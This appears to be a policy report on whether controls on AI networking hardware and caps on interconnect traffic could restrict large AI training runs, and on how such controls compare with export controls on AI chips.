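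Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds after 20 minutes of computing, with connections limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These figures are inconsistent, because downloading 19 updates of 2 GB each in 70 seconds requires about 4.3 gigabits per second. The limits may have been in megabytes per second. If the printed limits are right, each exchange would take about 12 minutes, and the GPUs would spend 62% of their time computing instead of the reported 94.5%. Training would be practical at either speed.

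The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which had trained on almost twice as many tokens in a single data centre. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for LLaMA-2-70B. The two models used different data and training recipes, so the differences between their scores don't measure the effect of slow links alone.

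| Model | Parameters | Most copies at once | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | About 14 | Below LLaMA-2-7B on all seven tests, with half as many tokens |
| Google, dense | 5 billion | 8 | 69.8% on text, against 70.1% for ordinary training |
| Google, mixture of experts | 2.8 billion active | 8 | 67.9% on text, against 68.4% |
| Google, four regions | 12 billion | Not stated | No separate scores |
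| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 20 | Close to LLaMA-2-70B |

Some attempts have worked less well. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained over the internet with a different method, scored 24.2% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing among four answers. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that longer gaps between exchanges make the results worse because the copies of the model drift apart. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes the exchanges as still heavy on bandwidth and easily disrupted by slow participants.

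Compression has limits too. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated training over long-distance fibre and found that a tiny model needed about 5 bits per value. A 70-million-parameter language model tolerated 1 bit early in training, but Reddy did not measure what a language model needs later. Small errors can also build up. With 4-bit updates, the tiny model's loss was 2% worse than normal after 40 rounds and 86% worse after 640. The penalty disappeared, with no extra bandwidth, when the central server applied the same rounded update as the sites.

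The main uncertainty is scale, because nobody has published a low-communication training run as large as those behind today's frontier models. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3 took roughly eight times as many, and today's frontier models take far more. Google has strong reasons to attempt a low-communication run at that scale regardless of export controls, because the method lets it combine distant data centres and keep training when chips fail. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, eight independent copies did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can drop failed chips and continue.

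### Diversion and existing equipment

A buyer might also get the restricted hardware anyway. In November 2026, loan documents showed that a Chinese company had pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack in a Shanghai data centre as security for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) loan. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg used a public warranty database to trace the rack's serial number to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. Another company listed a GB200 server and 32 H200 servers at the same site, which is linked to Alice Huang, the founder of a Singapore company under US investigation. Gigabyte would not say who first bought the rack, and it is unclear how the rack reached Shanghai.

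The rack found in China contains 72 GPUs and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed such products were too big to smuggle. The rack shows that size alone doesn't keep this equipment out of China, though one rack is not evidence of large-scale diversion.

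A diverted rack comes with NVLink switches and adapters, so the buyer needs only leaf and spine switches to connect it to other racks. Supplying 8,192 GPUs would take 114 such racks, weighing about 170 tonnes. The 192 switches that connect them would weigh about 6 tonnes, assuming 30 kilograms each. A group that can divert the racks could divert the switches with little extra effort.

Diverted hardware often arrives in small, mixed lots, which are hard to combine in one ordinary training run. Low-communication training methods reduce this problem. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained one model on two generations of TPU that ran at different speeds, and it scored about as well as a model trained synchronously, with all copies waiting for each other.

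Buyers also keep the switches they already have. Suppose a buyer has 8,192 accelerators, each with 400 Gb/s of network capacity, and doubles their number four times, to 131,072, without adding network capacity. Each accelerator's share would fall to 25 Gb/s, enough to train the 100-billion-parameter model with steps at most a fifth longer. The buyer would probably want to train a much larger model with that many accelerators, so the old network would eventually become a serious constraint. That could take several years, giving the buyer time to look for substitutes.

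### How large a cut would stop training

Denying this hardware could plausibly cut the bandwidth per accelerator by a factor of two to eight, from 800 Gb/s to between 400 and 100 Gb/s. A buyer who had to rely on the 25 Gb/s ports of ordinary servers would face a 32-fold cut, but this is unlikely because 400 Gb/s equipment is already widespread and Chinese companies can make some of their own.

Link speeds would have to be cut much further to slow training seriously, especially if the buyer changes its training method. The table shows how slow the links to each group of 64 accelerators would have to be for training the 100-billion-parameter model to take twice as long. Normally, each group has 64 links of 400 Gb/s, or 25,600 Gb/s in total. The table assumes that communication never overlaps with computing. The last row also assumes that a central server compresses the combined update as heavily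 as Covenant's participants compressed theirs.

| Method | Size of one update | Bandwidth that doubles training time | Cut from normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange every step, 16 bits per value | 200 GB | 320 Gb/s | 80-fold |
| Exchange every 30 steps, 16 bits | 200 GB | 10.7 Gb/s | 2,400-fold |
| Exchange every 30 steps, 4 bits | 50 GB | 2.7 Gb/s | 9,600-fold |
| Exchange every 30 steps, Covenant's compression | 2.7 GB | 0.15 Gb/s | 175,000-fold |

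The lower three rows are optimistic because they assume 128 copies, while the published runs had no more than about 20. But a buyer with 64-port switches could build four full-speed groups of 2,048 accelerators, using 384 switches in all, and use slow links only between the groups. Google's tests suggest that training with only four copies would cause little loss of quality.

Stopping training would require a far deeper cut in bandwidth. After experiments on four GPUs, Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a limit of 1 megabyte per second between servers to prevent ordinary training from finishing in a reasonable time. If that limit applied to each group of 64 accelerators in the example, one ordinary exchange of gradients would take more than four days. That would cut bandwidth by a factor of about three million. Refusing to sell AI networking hardware could not achieve this, because even a basic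 office network port carries 125 megabytes per second.

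## Could the network itself enforce or report limits on use?

A limit on interconnect traffic inside a data centre could hold that traffic far lower than denying the supply of network equipment could. A government or treaty partner could also require the owner to let an inspector measure the traffic. Such a limit looks feasible to build, but it is harder to set one that suits every legitimate use, to prove that no data takes another route, and to keep up with training methods that need less communication.

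### Why traffic can separate training from inference

In ordinary training, every copy of the model combines its gradient with those of all the others at each step. Copies that serve users don't need to do this, because each one answers requests independently. In both cases, the accelerators that share one copy exchange a lot of data among themselves, so the difference appears only in the traffic entering and leaving the group.

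Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the difference between training and serving traffic for the 671-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier. If a training step takes 10 seconds, each group sends and receives about 270 GB of gradients per second. A group of 72 GPUs that serves users at 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, with two bytes per token, needs only 1.4 MB/s, almost 200,000 times less. The estimates are rough, but even if they were off by a factor of 100, the difference would still be almost 2,000-fold.

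The gap shrinks if the boundary is in the wrong place. Large inference systems often spread one model over many servers. Some also use an arrangement NVIDIA calls disaggregated, in which one set of accelerators processes the prompt, another generates the answer, and large intermediate results pass between them. A cap around each eight-GPU server would cripple such a system. The boundary has to enclose everything that serves one copy of the model, which today often means at least a rack.

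### Designs for a cap

The "fixed set" of chips described earlier comes from a 2024 proposal by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest protecting the list of chips in the set with a hardware root of trust, a small circuit whose keys the owner cannot change. The chips would test for altered firmware or additional chips and disable themselves if they found either. Accelerators fail regularly in large clusters, so the design also needs a secure way to authorise replacements, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an open problem.

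Their alternative, the adjustable cap, gives each chip a cryptographic identity. A chip checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it, and refuses to connect to more than a permitted number of chips. Making that number adjustable adds a risk, because anyone who could forge the regulator's authorisation could raise the limit.

Both designs need new chips or at least new firmware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a cap that inspectors could add to existing data centres. In their example, 128 chips keep their fast links to one another, but their connection to the outside is fast enough for text but too slow for gradients. They expect this to need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need access to the building, but not to the operator's code.

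The simplest version might not need a programmable device. The operator could unplug the fast network between pods and give each pod an ordinary 1 Gb/s port, which cannot run faster no matter what software controls it. Inspectors could see that the fast cables were gone, but they would need seals or cameras to make sure nobody plugged them back in between visits.

A DPU is an intermediate option. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that the company Amodo Design built a prototype in 2026 that used DPUs to cap the traffic of each tray of accelerators. They cite the prototype as support for the idea but give no measurements from it.

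Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* combines a cap with routing restrictions. Each pod is just large enough to serve the biggest permitted model. A router sends every user request to a randomly chosen pod, and pods cannot communicate directly with each other, which makes it hard to train a model across them. Auditors would have to control which pods each router serves. Operators would also have to run web searches, code execution and other AI agent tools outside the pods. Lucid Computing expects this to require modest re-engineering of plain text services but to disrupt research work much more. Nobody had built the design or tested it against attacks when the company described it.

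### Taps that record content

Unlike a cap, which depends only on how much data crosses a link, a network tap copies the data, so an inspector can also check what it was. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how this could work between parties that distrust each other. The operator declares what its accelerators are doing. The tap records the time of each message and a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The operator keeps the messages themselves. The inspector later checks whether the hashes match the declared work, for example by having a trusted cluster repeat a sample of it.

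Checking a data centre's work by repeating it on a second cluster could show things that a cap cannot, such as which of two models the data centre was running, but it is much more demanding. GPUs don't always produce exactly the same result twice, so an honest operator could fail the check. Both sides would also have to trust the second cluster with valuable model weights and users' data.

Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, and taps on the links between accelerators roughly 0.2% to 1.5%. Even at that cost, the taps between accelerators would probably record only random samples. On optical fibre, a simple splitter can divert some of the light without delaying the rest. Copper cables have no equivalent, so tapping them requires changing the switch chip or the chips that boost signals along the cable, which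 would need the manufacturer's cooperation. NVLink connections inside a rack, which carry the fastest traffic, use copper and are therefore the hardest to record.

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested whether current hardware could compute the fingerprints quickly enough. A server with a 32-core processor kept up with a 400 Gb/s link when using a fast hash function on packets of at least 1,500 bytes. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU reached only about 162 Gb/s, even with its built-in encryption circuits. One server per link would be impractical in a data centre with more than 10,000 links, so Amodo Design thinks some inspection schemes will need special chips. Counting bytes takes far less computation, so a DPU too slow for hashing could still enforce a cap.

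The designs place trust in different people and equipment:

| Design | What must be trusted | Who needs physical access |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | The chip maker and the chips' resistance to tampering | The installer, then inspectors occasionally |
| Adjustable cap | The same, plus whoever issues authorisations | Inspectors occasionally |
| Slow links added to an existing data centre | Inspectors, seals and cameras | Inspectors, repeatedly |
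| DPU limiter | The DPU's firmware and whoever can change it | Inspectors, to check that every route passes through a DPU |
| Network tap | The tap, and any cluster that repeats the work | Inspectors, to install and guard the taps |

Operators have reasons to distrust the inspector's equipment too. For example, a tap could leak model weights. Cankaya suggests keeping the tap simple and adding an optical splitter to its output, so that the operator can check every bit sent to the inspector.

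### A prototype on four GPUs

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published the most complete public test of an interconnect limit. They rented two servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs, and connected them over 100 Gb/s Ethernet. A small program on each server measured its traffic every 15 seconds and sent the results to a database, which could raise an alarm.

To represent forbidden training, the researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters) for 400 steps and also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion parameters. To represent permitted use, they ran a 70-billion-parameter language model, an image generator and a video generator.

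| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Low-communication training | Peaks of 150 to 200 MB/s, with almost nothing in between |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Text inference | About 10 kB/s on average |
| Proposed limit | 1 MB/s |

One graph in their article shows ordinary training averaging about 1 GB/s, still a thousand times the limit. Video generation also stayed under the limit, because each clip takes so long to compute that the server rarely has anything to send.

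The low-communication run tested whether a developer could hide training by exchanging updates only every 500 steps. This cut total traffic about a hundredfold, from over 10 TB to around 100 GB. The monitor still detected the training, because each exchange produced a burst more than a hundred times the limit. A second alarm, for more than 2 GB in an hour, covers bursts that fall between the 15-second measurements.

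The test used a basic form of low-communication training, without the heavy compression that the Covenant-72B volunteers used. It therefore shows that making fewer exchanges is not enough to hide training, but it does not show that the monitor would detect the best published methods. A hard cap of 1 MB/s would have badly delayed this small run but not prevented it, because 100 GB would take 28 hours to cross the link.

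The main weakness of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, which they acknowledge, is that the party under inspection runs the monitoring software on its own machines. They call it "trivially spoofable". A stronger version would need proof that the monitor covers every link and that nobody has altered its reports. The prototype covered only the main network port and the connections inside each server.

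The hardware and models were also much smaller than those in commercial use. The language model fitted on one server, so the test provides little evidence about services that spread a model over dozens of GPUs. The test did not cover the small experiments that take up much of an AI company's computing, or scientific work such as weather simulation. Scher, one of the main proponents of interconnect limits, supervised the project, so a test by a more sceptical group would be valuable.

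### Choosing a limit

A limit of 1 MB/s would be too low for a modern rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin themselves estimate that 72 GPUs serving only text need 1.4 MB/s. In the image test, one server with two GPUs came close to the limit while handling one request every two seconds. At the same rate per GPU, a rack of 72 would need about 25 MB/s. An inspector could set a different limit for each service, but the operator would then need permission whenever it changed what the rack was doing.

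Lucid Computing recommends a limit of 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) for a rack of 72 GPUs. That is at least twice its estimate for a rack processing as many images as it can, and 125 times the prototype's limit.

Regulators have considered much looser limits. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that BIS once asked for comments on restricting communication outside an approved pod to less than 1 GB/s. If that limit applied to each chip, it would hardly be a barrier to training. An accelerator training the 100-billion-parameter model in the previous section sends 6.25 GB per step, so a 10-second step would take at most 63% longer. Ansari also found no quantitative analysis of which limits would stop frontier training while still allowing legitimate high-performance computing.

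The effect of a 1 Gb/s limit depends heavily on the training method. Under the assumptions of the last table in the previous section, with one rack for each copy of the 100-billion-parameter model, ordinary training would take about 320 times as long as normal. Training that exchanges full-sized updates every 30 steps would take about 12 times as long, and training with compression as strong as Covenant's would take only about 14% longer. The 14% figure is optimistic because it assumes 128 copies can train together without any loss of quality. Even so, a cap loose enough for image services may not stop low-communication training of a model that fits inside one rack.

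Lucid Computing limits its claims to larger models. Its example is a developer who tries to train a model with 60 trillion parameters in racks meant for serving one with 6 trillion. Training takes more memory than inference because accelerators must also store gradients and other working data. One copy of the larger model would need 480 to 960 TB, while a rack has 13.5 TB of fast memory. Each copy would therefore span 36 to 71 racks, and the constant traffic within it would have to cross the capped links.

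Lucid Computing estimates that such a run would take at least 350 times as much computing time as normal. The estimate comes from an appendix the company generated with Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic, and may be too high. The appendix assumes that a rack performs 720 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, but the rack's 16-bit speed of 180 quadrillion, given earlier, implies about half that. The lower speed would halve the slowdown to 175-fold, which would still be prohibitive.

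Any tight cap would make loading a model slow. A 6-trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter is 6 TB, which would take 13 hours to load into a pod at 1 Gb/s and more than two months at 1 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or sending models through a server that the inspector trusts, which would check that the data are an approved model. Loading only moves data into the pod, while training needs data to move both ways, so an inspector could allow fast transfers in but not out.

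### Training that avoids or needs little traffic

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer who avoids registration rules by spreading a training run over many small sites linked by ordinary 100 Mb/s internet connections. Rahman found that a run of 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, would need about $31 million of hardware, about three times the cost of the same run in one data centre.

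Slower connections raise the cost sharply, but only at the very low end:

| Connection per site | Hardware cost of a run of 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | $13 million |
| 100 Mb/s | $31 million |
| 30 Mb/s | $119 million |
| 10 Mb/s | $2.8 billion |

The prototype's limit of 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s) falls in the range where training becomes extremely expensive. Lucid Computing's limit of 1 Gb/s matches the row with the lowest cost. The comparison is rough, because Rahman's sites have much less computing power than a modern rack and so need less bandwidth to stay busy. It still suggests that a cap must be very tight to hinder training much.

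Rahman recommends against bandwidth caps because governments could not restrict home and office internet connections enough without harming everyone else. Inspectors in a declared data centre would not have that problem. Rahman prefers registering chips, rewarding whistleblowers, making short-notice inspections and limiting the memory of unregistered clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) also suggests a memory limit, and warns that lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters would make tracking them harder and more intrusive.

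Rahman fitted the simulation's main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times that number of copies. For a run as large as that of Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024, the simulated sites do only about 15% as much useful work as the same hardware in one place. That figure could change a great deal as researchers test larger runs. Covenant-72B, which appeared after Rahman had built the first version of the simulation, did better than several of the simulation's assumptions.

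Pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, is the hardest phase to run over slow links. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, consists largely of inference. LoRA, a method of adapting a finished model, trains only a few additional parameters, so its updates are small. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a cap would stop reinforcement learning or LoRA. In reinforcement learning, the copies of the model that practise need fresh weights from time to time, and an inspector might notice the repeated loading. Watching for this would not help if the whole process ran inside one pod.

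A cap on communication between pods cannot stop training inside a single pod. One NVIDIA GB200 rack has enough memory to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. At DeepSeek's efficiency of 44%, the rack would need about a year and a half to perform as many operations as that model's training required. That is too slow to compete with frontier developers, but each new generation of racks shortens the time. A limit on the number of chips in a pod would therefore have to fall as chips improve.

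### Switch, adapter or accelerator

Packet switches are the most convenient place for a cap because there are few of them. They already count the bytes that pass through each port, and many can limit a port's speed. If all traffic into and out of each pod passed through one leaf switch, an inspector would have to check only about 128 switches in a cluster of 8,192 accelerators. But the owner can bypass the switches by cabling adapters directly to each other, as in the switchless clusters described earlier, so a cap in the switches also requires regular inspection of the cables.

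An adapter or DPU is harder to bypass, because all traffic through its port has to cross it. The owner could still install another adapter, so inspectors would have to open servers and look for undeclared ones, including wireless devices. Operators already use both switches and DPUs to keep customers apart. Netris (2026), which sells software for this, sets boundaries in both, partly because some servers have no DPU.

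Optical circuit switches, as explained earlier, can keep TPU slices apart but cannot cap traffic or control the separate packet network.

In principle, the accelerator is the most secure place to enforce limits, because all data leaving the chip must pass through its ports. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that each accelerator could encrypt everything it sends, and that a regulator could control which other chips receive the keys. A cable added by the owner would then carry only unreadable data. NVIDIA's H100 GPU can already encrypt its traffic with the server's main processor, but NVLink would need similar circuits.

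| Location | Devices to check for 8,192 accelerators | Can it cap traffic? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf switch | About 128 | Yes | Cables can go round it |
| Adapter or DPU | At least 8,192, with one per accelerator | Yes | Owners can add undeclared adapters |
| Optical circuit switch | 96, for two TPU v4 pods | No, only open or close links | A separate packet network |
| Accelerator | 8,192 | Yes, with new features | Existing chips lack them |

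Wherever the cap sits, a few compromised devices could be enough to defeat it. O'Gara and colleagues point out that such devices could pass combined gradients between groups that are supposed to be separate. An owner would have to tamper with every chip, however, to defeat controls that act on each chip separately, such as a licence to operate.

### What current products can already do

Cloud companies already use DPUs to monitor and restrict customers who rent whole servers. NVIDIA advertises the BlueField-4 as a way to keep data-centre management separate from customers' work, at up to 800 Gb/s. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero-Trust Multi-DPU* (2026) explains how to set up the older BlueField-3 in a mode that treats its host server as untrusted, along with a service that reports the DPU's measurements. According to Tech Field Day, a BlueField DPU can also send a record of every packet to an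 outside collector.

AMD sells similar equipment. Its Salina DPU can sit directly on the network cable, which AMD calls "bump in the wire" mode. It then takes only electrical power from the server, so it needs no software there. AMD also describes DPUs that copy a customer's traffic to security tools without letting an attacker inside the customer's machine detect the copying or switch it off.

These products provide much of what a cap needs, but they protect the cloud company from its customers. In an arms-control agreement, the cloud company would itself be under inspection. It normally controls the DPU's settings and software, so it could change the limit or send false reports. An inspector would need to control the firmware, or at least be able to verify which version was running.

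NVIDIA's H100 shows how such proof can work. As Ansari describes, the factory fuses secret keys into the GPU, which then starts only with validly signed firmware. The GPU can also produce a signed report of its state for a separate processor to check, a process called attestation. A DPU or switch enforcing a treaty would need all these features, and the inspector would also have to trust whoever signs the firmware. A Chinese inspector, for example, might not accept NVIDIA's signature alone.

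Licensing also has a commercial precedent, as Intel sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. Kulp and colleagues proposed a stricter version for AI, in which a GPU would drop to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. A switch or adapter could similarly drop to 1 Gb/s unless a regulator renewed its permission to run faster. The device would then slow down if its owner cut off contact with the regulator, but a fault in the licensing system could also severely slow a legitimate data centre.

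Ansari rates networking limits built into chips as speculative, but expects external limits on cluster size to need only engineering work. For comparison, Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Rahman notes that owners can add a fixed set to accelerators already in use only if the chips have suitable firmware, so those accelerators might never get one. An agreement needed within a year or two would therefore have to rely on slow external links and people who check them.

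Ansari argues that hardware for such an agreement should meet the standard nuclear inspectors use, which requires equipment to reveal tampering but not to prevent it. A broken seal or a missing log would then be grounds for an inspection. This works only if inspectors can enter the building soon enough to find out what the accelerators have been used for.

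## Could networking controls replace controls on AI chips?

Controls on networking hardware probably couldn't replace controls on AI chips. Most of what AI developers do with these chips doesn't need a fast network between racks, so a buyer with plenty of chips and poor switches would still have most of what chip controls are meant to withhold. Networking controls are more promising as an addition to chip controls, especially in an agreement that limits training.

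### Three positions

The argument for replacing chip controls with networking controls is that every very large training run needs a network, whichever accelerators it uses. A government that controlled networks could let universities, hospitals and small companies buy accelerators freely but still stop anyone from connecting tens of thousands of them. It would deal with only four designers of switch chips outside China. It would no longer have to rewrite its chip threshold whenever a company released an accelerator just below it.

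The main proposals for interconnect limits don't call for replacing controls on chips. Scher and Thiergart want such limits alongside chip tracking. To verify a limit on training, their inspectors would first locate the chips, then rule out sites that could not support a large run, then check the remaining sites using interconnect limits among other methods. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many data centres work as one.

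Others might argue that networking controls would add little and have serious drawbacks. Export rules already cover the switches inside restricted racks, and Chinese suppliers could replace many of the others within a few years. The controls would also require more licences for ordinary data centres and give Beijing a reason to cut off supplies of optical transceivers. Criticism of the 2022 chip rule gives this view some support. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that BIS overestimated link speed as a chokepoint, because manufacturers could understate a chip's speed or sell chips whose speed the buyer could change later. But the paper discusses the links on accelerators and doesn't assess a control on switches.

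### Accelerators and networking hardware compared

Ansari gives three reasons why governments focus on computing: training runs need visible infrastructure and a lot of power, governments can deny buyers advanced chips, and operations per second can be counted. Networking hardware does worst on the third. The Fire-Flyer cluster has about 82 accelerators per switch, while AMD's cost comparison has 21. An inspector who found 192 switches could therefore infer anywhere from about 4,000 to 16,000 accelerators, and wouldn't know how fast they were.

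An accelerator's specification gives its speed directly. The research organisation Epoch AI converts chips into "H100 equivalents" by comparing their peak 8-bit speeds, so one of Amazon's Trainium2 chips counts as about two-thirds of an H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. That estimate starts from OpenAI's own figures for electrical power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a separate estimate of 1.64 million, based on cloud spending.

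| Test | Accelerators | Switches and adapters |
|---|---|---|
| What a buyer loses without them | Both training and inference | Mainly the speed of training across many racks |
| How directly they measure computing power | Directly, through rated speed | Indirectly, and the ratio varies at least fourfold |
| How easy they are to count and trace | Thousands of expensive units | Hundreds of cheaper switches, but thousands of adapters |
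| Ordinary trade affected | Graphics and scientific computing | Web hosting, storage and telecoms |
| How long the advantage lasts | Longer, because substitutes need much more factory capacity and advanced memory | Shorter, because older factories can make usable switch chips |

China's shortage of accelerators is also much easier to measure than its shortage of switches. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the new licensing policy could let Chinese buyers purchase almost a million H200s. That is more than twice the number of comparable accelerators that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

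### How developers divide their computing

The value of a networking control depends on how much computing goes into large training runs. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D computing and $2.7 billion on inference that year, a split of about 60 to 40, according to Epoch AI's analysis of figures reported by The Information.

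Only a small part of the R&D half goes into the runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

| Company and period | Spending on R&D computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
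| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. If OpenAI's share was the same in 2025, final runs took about 5% of its total computing. Pretraining, the phase that most needs a fast network, took less than that, because Denain and Wu count post-training as part of a final run. The 5% figure is rough because it combines data from two years and treats spending as if it were computing.

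Even if pretraining takes a small share of spending, a developer cannot make a new base model without it, and some experiments also need large clusters. But a developer behind the frontier may not need a very large network for either. MiniMax's final runs cost about $32 million in total. At $2 per GPU-hour, near the middle of the range that Denain and Wu assume, that would pay for about 1,800 GPUs running all year. A two-tier network of 96 older switches could connect them.

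A developer can also start from an existing model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that the company made by continuing the pretraining of an existing model and then applying large-scale reinforcement learning.

Inference is also becoming more important as companies use more AI agents. According to a November 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agents that work on separate tasks don't need to exchange gradients, so a government that withheld only switches would hardly reduce the number of agents a rival could run.

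### Reinforcement learning over slow links

Much of the recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training drove 18 months of improvement. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the marketing firm Digital Applied, says Cursor disclosed that it used more computing for reinforcement learning on Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model, though this is second-hand evidence about one specialised product. SemiAnalysis also says OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems, so a control that blocked large pretraining runs would still matter.

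Reinforcement learning needs less from the network because it is largely inference. Copies of the model practise tasks, and a trainer, which may be a single group of accelerators, learns from their transcripts and sends them updated weights. *AuroraRL* (2026) explains that when this work spans several regions, the critical traffic is the weights sent from the trainer to the copies, rather than gradients exchanged between trainers.

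*TensorHub* (2026) tested this with the trainer in one data centre and the copies in another, connected by ordinary internet protocols. When every copy fetched its weights across the slow link, each GPU waited 7.8 seconds of a 68-second step. When most copies instead fetched the weights over the fast network inside the second data centre, their wait fell to 0.45 seconds and the whole step took 60 seconds.

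Compression reduces the traffic much further. Each update in reinforcement learning is so small that most weights don't change once the software rounds them to 16 bits, so the trainer can send only the ones that change. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that this cuts the data by a factor of up to about 100 without changing the result. A similar method worked in a live test over the public internet, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026).

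For a model with 100 billion parameters, a hundredfold reduction would shrink each update from 200 GB to 2 GB. Sending 2 GB takes 16 seconds at 1 Gb/s, the cap Lucid Computing recommends for a rack, which fits easily within a step like the one in the *TensorHub* test. It takes 33 minutes at 1 MB/s, the prototype's limit. The copies would then practise with outdated weights most of the time, and the model would probably learn more slowly.

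A cap could allow fast transfers into a pod but not out, so that operators could load models. This would hinder reinforcement learning even less, because the copies of the model receive large updates and send back only text.

Companies already spread reinforcement learning over long distances. Cursor says it trained Composer 2 with a reinforcement-learning system "spanning multiple regions". *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*, from Cursor's supplier Fireworks AI, mentions three or four clusters around the world that exchanged compressed weights. These clusters presumably had fast networks inside them, so the example shows only that the links between clusters can be slow.

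A control on scale-out switches would also miss any pretraining run that fits inside one pod. Google's TPU 8t pod and Huawei's planned Atlas 950 each have at least four times as many accelerators as DeepSeek used to train V3. To affect single-pod runs, a government would have to control the scale-up network inside the pod, which the buyer normally gets with the accelerators.

### Weaker chips on a strong network

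Chip controls have the opposite gap, because a buyer can connect many chips that each fall below the threshold. CSIS says that BIS underestimated this approach in its 2022 rule and responded in 2023 by lowering its threshold from 4,800 to 1,600. Ansari points out that export controls rest on the assumption that governments can stop restricted buyers from combining weaker chips, but don't provide a way to do so.

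A chip just under the 1,600 threshold has about a tenth of the rated performance of an H200, so matching 8,192 H200s would take about 82,000 of them. The buyer might not need more scale-out switches, because ten chips could share one 400 Gb/s port. Joining the chips that hold a single copy of the model would be harder, because they would have to exchange partial results several times in every layer. If a copy needs 64 H200s, it would need about 640 of the weaker chips, nearly nine times the number of GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack.

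Among networking hardware, controls on scale-up switches would add the most to chip controls, because they could stop a buyer from combining many weak chips into a good training system. But Huawei already makes its own scale-up switches, so the controls would most affect the smaller Chinese accelerator companies.

China may also have enough accelerators to build larger clusters than it has now. SemiAnalysis once argued that the chips China had imported and made would be enough for the world's largest training cluster if put in one place. The largest known Chinese clusters were then about a third the size of the largest American ones. The comparison may be out of date, but it suggests that concentrating chips can matter as much as getting more of them. Denying China switches would make it harder to concentrate chips, though China could avoid part of the problem by splitting a training run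 between several sites.

### Denying computing to a rival

Withholding accelerators from a rival state reduces everything its AI industry can do, while withholding networking equipment usually does much less damage. Suppose the rival's developers use half their computing for R&D and 5% for final training runs, as OpenAI may have done in 2025. With links of only 25 Gb/s, training the dense 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would waste up to a sixth of the accelerators' time. The rival would lose less than 1% of its total computing if this affected only final runs, and up to about 8% if it affected all R&D. A government could do the same damage by withholding an equal share of the accelerators.

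The loss could be much larger for a mixture-of-experts model whose experts are on different eight-GPU servers. Training would run at about a fifth of its normal speed, so the rival would lose 4% of its computing if only final runs slowed down and 40% if all R&D did. The 40% figure is unlikely because many experiments fit on one server and 400 Gb/s equipment is already common in China.

This also limits what a government could gain by selling H200s to China but withholding NVIDIA's network equipment. Tang and Tran say that the H200 is generally thought to beat Huawei's accelerators in cluster-scale networking, software and performance per watt, so withholding the equipment would remove part of the H200's advantage. Withholding it would not affect the links inside each server. Eight H200s in one server have about 1.1 TB of memory in total, enough to serve a 671-billion-parameter model at one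 byte per parameter without a fast external network.

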